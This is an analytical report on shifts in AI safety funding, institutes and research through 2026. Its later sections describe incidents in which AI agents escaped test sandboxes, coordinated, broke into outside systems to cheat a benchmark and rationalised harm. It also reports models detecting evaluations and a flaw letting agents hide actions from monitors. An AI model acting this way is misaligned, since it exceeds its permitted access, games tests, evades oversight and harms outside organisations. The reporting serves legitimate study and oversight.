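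| Computing power | Chip-hours for safety research and for monitoring, listed separately, with the company's total and the requests it refused | Whether research shrank while routine monitoring grew |
| Power to stop a release | Who could delay each model, what they recommended and who made the final decision | Whether executives ever accepted a costly recommendation |

OpenAI's staff and computing figures should go back to July 2023, and figures for Anthropic's releases should start well before February 2026. Otherwise a company could start counting after a setback and report steady growth. A company could withhold its exact number of chips for commercial reasons and let an auditor confirm the percentages.

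The figures on releases are the most important and the easiest to misread. A company that never delayed a model may have ignored its safety staff, or its models may have been safe. It is more useful to look at cases where safety staff recommended a delay that would have cost the company significant money. If executives agreed in four out of five such cases, the staff had power. If the staff made no such recommendation in three years, someone should ask whether they thought recommending a delay was pointless.

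OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access to its safety work. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will each study part of that work from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

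The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six has four months. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions.

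In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

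Even with better access, the four assessments wouldn't answer most of the questions in the table. They examine how models behave and how well safeguards work, and none of their published descriptions includes the safety research budget or a record of who overruled whom. For example, Apollo could conclude that OpenAI's monitoring works well without learning whether a safety researcher had asked to delay a launch.

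A court might eventually obtain those records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If a state with subpoena power has had this much trouble, a donor or a job applicant can't expect to find out by asking.

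## Changes in what gets funded and studied

Research topics can fade at government institutes, foundations and universities even when budgets hold steady or grow. Work on an automated alignment researcher faded in a similar way at OpenAI after the Superalignment team closed.

Sometimes researchers test a method, find it disappointing and try something else, as they should. At other times a minister, donor or university changes what gets funded or studied for reasons that have little to do with any result. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the change would still have happened if the latest research had gone well.

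### Britain and the United States drop "safety"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and closer ties to defence and cybersecurity bodies. The institute would study how people might use AI to develop weapons, attack computer systems or commit crimes such as fraud. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

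Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and told the UK Parliament that the new name better described what the team had always worked on. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the same argument. Others thought the work was being cut. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure from the one the institute received in November 2023. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, feared nobody would deal with harms the government had promised to tackle through the old institute.

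Both accounts could be true. The institute's scientists may have spent nearly all their time on weapons and cyberattacks while bias was formally part of their job. In that case, the announcement changed little immediately but made new work on bias much less likely. The government didn't justify the narrower remit by finding that bias was harmless or impossible to study, so better research on bias probably wouldn't have kept it in the remit.

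The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since changed its name again. Cummings (2026) reports in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that the centre's duties grew from a handful of voluntary evaluations to 17 specific tasks under the Trump administration. In February 2026 the centre launched an initiative on security and identity standards for AI agents.

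The centre's budget for 2026 is almost certainly $10 million, the figure given by both the Associated Press and Almeida (2026) in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*. Cummings puts it at $55 million, but Almeida's article, published on the same website on the same day, attributes the other $45 million to AI research at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Divided equally, $10 million would provide less than $600,000 for each of the 17 tasks.

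Congress rejected proposed cuts of 43% to NIST as a whole. However, the centre no longer publishes its research, so outsiders can look up how much money it receives but can't judge most of the work it pays for. The American change is therefore harder to assess than the British one, where the institute's grant programmes at least show what it wants to study.

### Alignment research under the security label

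Less than three weeks after the renaming, the British institute opened a Challenge Fund for outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund offers £5 million for work on protecting critical systems and preventing misuse. An older scheme on the wider effects of AI on society and infrastructure has closed to applications, though the AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists 20 projects still under way.

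The Alignment Project suggests that the change of name did not push out alignment research. The pooled fund is more than five times the size of the Challenge Fund. Besides OpenAI and Microsoft, its backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Schmidt Sciences and two smaller philanthropic funders, according to Manifund. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was supporting the institute's alignment work in particular, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

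Other governments have joined in. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that a Canadian research organisation added four projects in February 2026, each receiving up to $165,000 a year. If all four received the maximum, the $1 million would last about 18 months. The money comes through the research programme of Canada's institute. Unlike its renamed British partner, the institute still has "safety" in its name, but the two evidently want much the same research.

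The American government also plans to fund work that overlaps with alignment research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) introduces a programme run by DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation, working with CAISI. It covers interpretability (making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people), control (keeping a system's behaviour within limits that people can check) and robustness against deliberate attack. Some of the control work is meant to prepare for more capable future systems.

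DARPA (2026) traces the programme to a single recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Eight frontier AI companies attended a workshop in January 2026. The organisers used the views of the companies and of defence and intelligence officials to draw up a list of 15 research challenges, which they intend to revise every six months.

| Programme | Subjects | Size of each award | Latest state |
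|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund (Britain) | Misuse, cyberattacks, protection of critical systems | £50,000 to £200,000 | Opened in March 2025 |
| Alignment Project (Britain and partners) | Alignment | Typically £50,000 to £1 million | More than £27 million pooled, with first grants to 60 projects |
| AI Forge (United States) | Interpretability, control, robustness | $750,000 to $3 million, for up to a year | In June 2026, due to launch that summer |

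The American award sizes come from Granted AI, which helps researchers find grants. DARPA and its partners used the June call only to ask which research groups could do the work, before a nonprofit set up a forum to fund it. Granted AI warned universities that the call was not an offer of money.

AI Forge could suit short experiments on current models much better than slow theoretical work. A group that needs three years to develop a method would have to win a new award each year, and the list of challenges could change six times before the group finished. The programme is also meant to serve national security agencies, whose problems overlap only partly with those of alignment researchers. Both want to know whether a model is hiding something from its operators, but it would be much harder to interest an intelligence agency in a theory of what an ideal reasoner should want.

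### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case of researchers changing direction because of evidence also comes from interpretability. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders, which are meant to make a language model's internal states readable.

A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a person looking at the list can't tell what the model has noticed. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild the list x from a large dictionary of patterns, d₁ to dₙ, using only a few at a time:

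x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of one pattern, usually zero. Training reduces the total

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of patterns with f above zero).

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt list, and λ sets the penalty for using more patterns. Some of the team's dictionaries had about 131,000 patterns. Researchers hoped each pattern would match a concept a person could name, such as violence or a question mark. But nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to compare the patterns with, and it isn't clear that such a list exists.

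Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried using the tool for a practical job, detecting prompts in which the user wants to do harm. They compared it with a linear probe, a much simpler detector that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the original list. They expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, because it learns directly from labelled examples. They thought a detector built from a few meaningful patterns would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data.

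They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and two of these appeared only in the test. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

The probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A detector using a single pattern from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 patterns did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

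Part of the reason may be that the autoencoder discarded information the probe needed. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt list x̂ instead of the original, and its performance fell by 0.048 on new prompts but by less than 0.001 on the training data.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped to clean the data used to train the probe. One of the autoencoders' best patterns for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed differences like this before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned them. Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found these problems in other ways, given more time.

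The researchers did not think one disappointing test was enough to change direction, but several other groups had found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods could match the apparent benefits of autoencoders. The same group's *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how early results repeatedly looked promising until the group worked hard on the method they were comparing against, and the advantage vanished. These findings are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. But the researchers had wanted autoencoders to succeed, so motivated reasoning would more likely have biased them toward positive results.

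In March 2025 the DeepMind team cut its basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the whole field had invested too much in them. The decision seems to have been based on evidence. The team had said that a good result would have been a sign that autoencoders deserved further work, and it had not lost its funding. MIRI's retreat from technical research was similar in that respect, though DeepMind's team had a much more specific result to support its decision.

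### What interpretability researchers did next

The team continued some work on the tool. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. Making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The company believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Some of the new autoencoders use a training technique that Smith and colleagues had singled out as promising in March. A count of published tools would suggest that DeepMind's interest in sparse autoencoders grew that year, even though it cut back its research on them.

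Much of the team's other work did change. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now choose a practical safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and check their progress on a measurable task. In 2024 they had instead measured how accurately autoencoders rebuilt a model's internal states, and they think that work would have gone much faster if they had used the new approach from the start.

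Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to this awareness, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Despite years of work on autoencoders, they did no better than this simple method.

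One commenter on the *Pragmatic Vision* post thought it was nearly impossible to predict the value of the most important breakthroughs. Newton couldn't have named a practical use for his mechanics before inventing it, let alone one achievable within ten years. This is a fair objection to making everyone adopt the new approach, but a weaker one to a single team changing its own plans, especially since Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering could still succeed and don't ask others to stop. Smith and colleagues had also admitted that it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from a fixable one.

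The researchers seem to have stayed. Six of the eight named on the March post about autoencoders are also named on the December post, as is Joshua Engels, who had worked on the parallel study. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin says the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, even though Nanda thought its most ambitious goal was probably dead.

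There isn't a good before-and-after count for interpretability as a whole. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents were working on the pragmatic approach. That is a rough figure for a newly named category, and the people listed under it include Dario Amodei, who presumably doesn't work on it full-time because he runs Anthropic. Spending is even harder to trace because much of the work happens inside companies. But the American government still made interpretability one of AI Forge's three subjects more than a year after the DeepMind result.

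### How much Open Philanthropy spent on evaluations

Open Philanthropy's public database shows that a large share of its 2024 grant money for technical AI safety went to evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Readers could easily have seen this as another change of direction and concluded that the largest philanthropic funder was losing interest in alignment.

An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the count was misleading because the organization had run an open call for evaluation projects, which brought in many such grants at once, and because the database didn't yet include everything it had approved.

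For example, suppose a funder's database lists $20 million of technical grants, of which $13 million (65%) is for evaluations. If the funder has also approved $10 million for interpretability but hasn't published it, the true share for evaluations is 43%. Suppose also that $9 million of the evaluations money came through an open call. If the funder runs an equally large call for interpretability the next year, the database will seem to show a second change of direction, even if the funder planned both calls from the start.

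Manifund's figures for 2026 support the point about unpublished grants. At the start of November, the public database listed 75 grants for that year from Coefficient's main AI fund, worth $240.6 million in total. It left out a $160 million grant to Resolution, announced in July, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Together, those two commitments are worth nearly as much as the 75 published grants, so sorting only the published grants by subject could give a badly distorted picture of the fund's spending.

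The 2024 share may still have been important, because an open call is a decision about what to fund and can change what researchers work on. A university group that would have studied interpretability may write an evaluation proposal because money is available for evaluations, then hire people to carry it out. The grantmaker's reply also doesn't make clear whether Open Philanthropy had lost confidence in other topics or simply thought evaluations were urgent.

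Open Philanthropy could have settled the question by publishing its rejections as well as its grants, sorted by subject. This would have shown whether its priorities had changed, so that it turned down many alignment projects it would have funded two years earlier, or whether few good alignment projects had applied. Without those figures, the case can't fairly be counted as a retreat from alignment research or as a response to evidence about what works.

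### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Unlike the researchers who lost their FTX grants, the Future of Humanity Institute had money but wasn't able to spend it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of AI. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving member of staff, tells its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

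In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. But the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring, and in 2020 it froze recruitment and fundraising. Much of the grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

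Sandberg describes the final years as a "gradual suffocation" by university bureaucracy. His colleagues joked about a unit of administrative work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

Sandberg admits that his account of the Future of Humanity Institute's closure is not neutral. He thinks the institute worked too quickly and informally for the faculty's rules, but a faculty might have good reasons to limit a fast-growing group that it had to administer. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, Sandberg also accepts that the institute may have needed to put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, on the philosophy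 news site Daily Nous, likewise attributes the closure to the faculty's decisions. Neither account suggests that the institute closed because its research had failed.

Much of the institute's AI research had already moved elsewhere. The AI governance team, which Allan Dafoe set up in 2017, became the institute's largest. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Other researchers went to new nonprofits. Several people who later mattered to AI safety had also worked at the institute, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a two-year programme for young researchers, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an intern.

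The institute looked for neglected questions, showed that researchers could make progress on them and, as it had always intended, moved on when others took them up. By 2024 many other organisations were working on AI safety and governance, so research on those topics could continue fairly easily after the institute closed. Newer topics were at greater risk. The institute had recently begun a programme on whether AI systems might be conscious and what that would mean for ethics and policy, and work on such a new subject is much harder to continue if its few researchers leave for different employers.

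The governance team's success after leaving suggests that the university, rather than the subject or a lack of money, was holding it back. The comparison is imperfect because the team was already growing and governments were becoming more interested in its work. But if it had stayed at Oxford, it would still have been under the hiring freeze, and the faculty's 2023 decision would have left any remaining staff looking for new jobs.

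## Safety work after the AI agent incidents of 2026

A harmful AI incident can bring safety researchers money and attention, while most other setbacks reduce both. The biggest test of this so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a safety evaluation where OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, but OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and mostly separate from one another.

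OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they learned, and broke into OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. They were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised what the others were doing and refused to join in.

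In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the immediate damage and let the tests resume because the people in charge of the response didn't know about the wider pattern. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later.

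OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The break-in was therefore partly a failure to use safety research the company had already paid for.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research could explain little about why. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excludes the warnings in May and June, and the six days after 13 July when the agents were back inside OpenAI's network unnoticed.

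### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and it later found a fourth case, from January. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

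Anthropic at first described these incidents as mainly operational failures. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic was also slow to find the incidents. A congressional letter published by Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest case then known, from April, went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement. The January case went undetected for more than half a year. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

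Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Meta disclosed another case that month, and in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

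These counts are a poor way to rank the companies because they depend heavily on how thoroughly each one searched its records.

### Pauses, a shelved release and staff moves

Several companies' agents caused harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about what they did next.

| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
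| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
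| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted on 28 September |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by shutting down a service that its training relied on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The two-week pause came later, and OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Besides the break-in, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mentions early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, so OpenAI might have paused even if Hugging Face had never noticed an intruder.

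OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but didn't say how many. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they should stop the activity.

These changes did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and repaired the flaws they found. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws from this review that affected its production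 safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs when they published their findings.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence than the training pauses that safety staff have some power, because a company can often make up for lost training time but earns nothing from a product it doesn't release. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. If that is right, their concerns led to a decision that probably cost the company a lot of money. But within weeks OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, and one of them says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns.

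Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Although the post is mostly about the summer's incidents, this effort began in early April, as Fortune (2026) also notes. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and the product teams stopped building most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before anyone at Anthropic knew about the break-ins.

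In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training tasks for a month. During the freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that rewarded cheating. This was useful safety work, but it too came before Anthropic had discovered the incidents, so it can't have been a response to them.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives better protection against theft of the model and better alignment as the two main reasons. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

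UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were on their way. Together they would be more than a tenth of the roughly 1,100 people Stephen McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025, though many will probably do security engineering rather than research. The April transfers were temporary, and Anthropic would need to publish staff numbers next summer to show whether the new ones last.

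Amodei said the delay was not due to any incident, but he may have meant only that nothing new had gone wrong in November. In August, Anthropic had written that the July incidents showed that its security work was even more urgent than it had believed. This could easily have influenced the higher standard it set three months later, so the incidents may have contributed indirectly to the delay, though there is no way to tell how much.

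The delay also counts against the strongest version of the competition argument, that a company with close rivals won't stop alone. In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause, but it then waited anyway. The delay is partial, because smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He has said he will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January, but nobody outside the company can make him do so.

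Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point about the summer's pauses, telling Fortune that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic's next step is a little more predictable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule under which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later models.

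### When an incident interrupts safety testing

Anthropic's August pauses stopped some safety work as well as training. Outside cybersecurity tests are one of the main ways for people who don't work at the company to learn what its unreleased models can do. Anthropic had good reason to stop them, because such tests had caused the harm. But a pause in testing can make a release more dangerous if the launch date doesn't move. A model due for six weeks of outside tests would get only two if testing stopped for the first four.

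When the tests resumed, Anthropic asked its partners to follow new rules. Partners should confirm before each test that the model can't reach the internet, unless the test needs it, and use software to monitor the model's reasoning and actions during the test. They should also make sure that each task has a solution, because agents are more likely to go beyond their limits when a task is impossible. Partners have to tell the model what it must not do, not just that it has no internet access, which had turned out to be false in the four incidents.

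These precautions are sensible, but they will probably make testing slower and more expensive. A large evaluator can handle the extra work more easily than a three-person group, so donors who want several independent evaluators may have to pay for the security each now needs.

The incidents also gave alignment researchers real cases to study. Anthropic had been looking for cheating in training since early 2025 and suspected that it contributed to the break-ins. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. In simulations based partly on the summer's events, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly.

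A second set of experiments recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models' outputs correctly described the situation as simulated. The researchers also found that one of their new monitors would have missed the original incident. The monitor reads a model's reasoning, and Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were at risk.

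METR has an agreement to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks and may interview Anthropic's employees about confidential matters. This is a broader scope than OpenAI gave METR in August, and METR's findings will be a useful check on Anthropic's account of its own models.

### Coefficient Giving's commitments

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. For comparison, the table also includes biosecurity figures from the same September announcement.

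| Year | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million by September |

The largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient Giving says most of the grants over $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks came in 2026.

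All of these are commitments. If the Redwood and Epoch grants pay out evenly, the roughly $138 million committed works out to about $58 million of spending a year, so some of the growth could come from longer grants.

McAleese's funding overview puts Open Philanthropy's 2024 giving at $63.6 million, well under half the $168 million that Coefficient now reports. The most likely reason is that he used the public grants database in January 2025, before many of the previous year's grants had appeared in it. Manifund has found that old grants continue to appear there. Coefficient's figure may also cover more kinds of work, since it includes security and fieldbuilding. Funding roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025 on Coefficient's own figures, but comparing McAleese's 2024 figure with Coefficient's 2025 figure would suggest that it rose more than fivefold.

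### Pledges in September and October

Other funders announced new money in the autumn, and some of them chose subjects that match the incidents closely.

| Funder | Announced | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | 14 September | €50 million over three to seven years | Grants through the GTR AI Safety Fund |
| Mercor, which sells AI training data | 15 September | $5 million | Researchers' time, computing costs and expert help |
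| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 September | $63.1 million | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | October | About $45 million | Grants in its first round |
| Nvidia | 13 October | $250 million over five years | Computing power for British researchers |

Nvidia's pledge is the largest, and it is plausibly connected to the incidents because it is specifically for research on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* names projects led by Oxford and University College London among the beneficiaries. But EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company is offering computing capacity rather than grants. Nvidia values the capacity at about $50 million a year, but a university can't use it to pay a researcher's salary.

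Mercor lists escape from test environments among the subjects it wants to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between AI companies, aimed partly at this kind of escape. The summer's events probably contributed to both decisions.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round is much weaker evidence. It closed to applicants on 22 April, long before the break-in became public. The final total was more than twice the top of the fund's estimate, but $29 million of it came from Dustin Moskovitz, who had joined Jaan Tallinn as a second donor that year. Lightcone Commons also grew. It was expected to total $15 million to $25 million when it launched in July, and it reached about $45 million by November. Moskovitz and Tallinn are among its donors too, so these rounds show existing donors giving more as well as some new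 money.

It is too early to say how many of these pledges will last. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cut its total by about $1.4 million within two weeks, and Lightcone Commons hadn't published a list of grants by 1 November. Beckers's €50 million could amount to nearly €17 million a year or about €7 million, depending on how long he takes to spend it.

### Whether the incidents caused the increase

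A simple way to look for an effect is to compare Coefficient's expected 2026 commitments with what they would be if they had kept growing at the 2025 rate. Commitments grew from $168 million to $351 million in 2025, a factor of 2.09. The same growth in 2026 would bring them to about $733 million. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion, which is at least $267 million above that trend.

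August could account for the whole excess. If the year's total is exactly $1 billion, the other 11 months average $59 million, slightly less than the $61 million a month that the earlier growth rate implies. August was also the first full month after OpenAI's disclosure, so the incidents may appear to explain the whole excess.

First, the $160 million Resolution grant was probably planned before OpenAI's disclosure. Coefficient announced it in July, and only ten days of the month remained after the disclosure, which seems too little time to plan a research organisation of that size. The grant isn't in the public database, so outsiders can't tell whether the August figure includes it. If it does, removing it would lower the year's total to about $840 million and the excess to $107 million.

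The trend is also shaky because it rests on two years. If commitments had risen by the same dollar amount as in 2025, they would have reached $534 million, and the excess would be $466 million. The figures don't show which forecast is better.

Coefficient said it was growing because it expected powerful AI sooner and wanted the field to be ready for new donors. Neither reason depends on the incidents. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November makes the hope of new donors look reasonable, since employees may eventually donate some of their shares. Coefficient had also run a project in the spring to speed up its grants. It mentions the Hugging Face break-in only once, when describing Redwood's part in the investigation.

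Coefficient may have motives that it doesn't list, so its biosecurity funding is a better check on why its AI safety funding grew. Biosecurity commitments also doubled in 2025, and had passed $150 million by early September 2026. At that pace they would reach about $220 million by the end of the year, more than three times the 2025 total, while AI safety commitments are on course to nearly triple. Rogue agents gave Coefficient no obvious reason to spend more on pandemic prevention, yet its biosecurity commitments grew at least as fast. This suggests that faster grantmaking and more willingness to make large grants explain much of the growth in both areas. The comparison isn't perfect, because the biosecurity budget is small enough for two or three big grants to change its growth rate.

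More capable agents may also have caused both the incidents and the rise in funding. Agents that can work for days without help are better able to break into a company, and they also make funders think that powerful AI is close. Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking mentions agents that write software as one reason he changed his mind. If more capable agents are driving both, incidents and funding would rise together even if no grantmaker had known about the Hugging Face incident.

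The incidents may still have had some effect. Coefficient has approved a large grant in under two weeks, so it could have responded to a July incident in August. The Redwood grant is the most likely example of such a response, though Redwood already had a strong record in research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. On present evidence, most of Coefficient's increase would probably have happened without the incidents, while Nvidia's and Mercor's pledges are more likely to have depended on them.

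Coefficient could settle much of the question from its own records.

| Record | If the incidents drove the growth | If earlier plans drove it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 budget as it stood in June | Well below $1 billion | Close to $1 billion |
| Date of the first conversation about each large grant | Mostly after 21 July | Mostly before 21 July |
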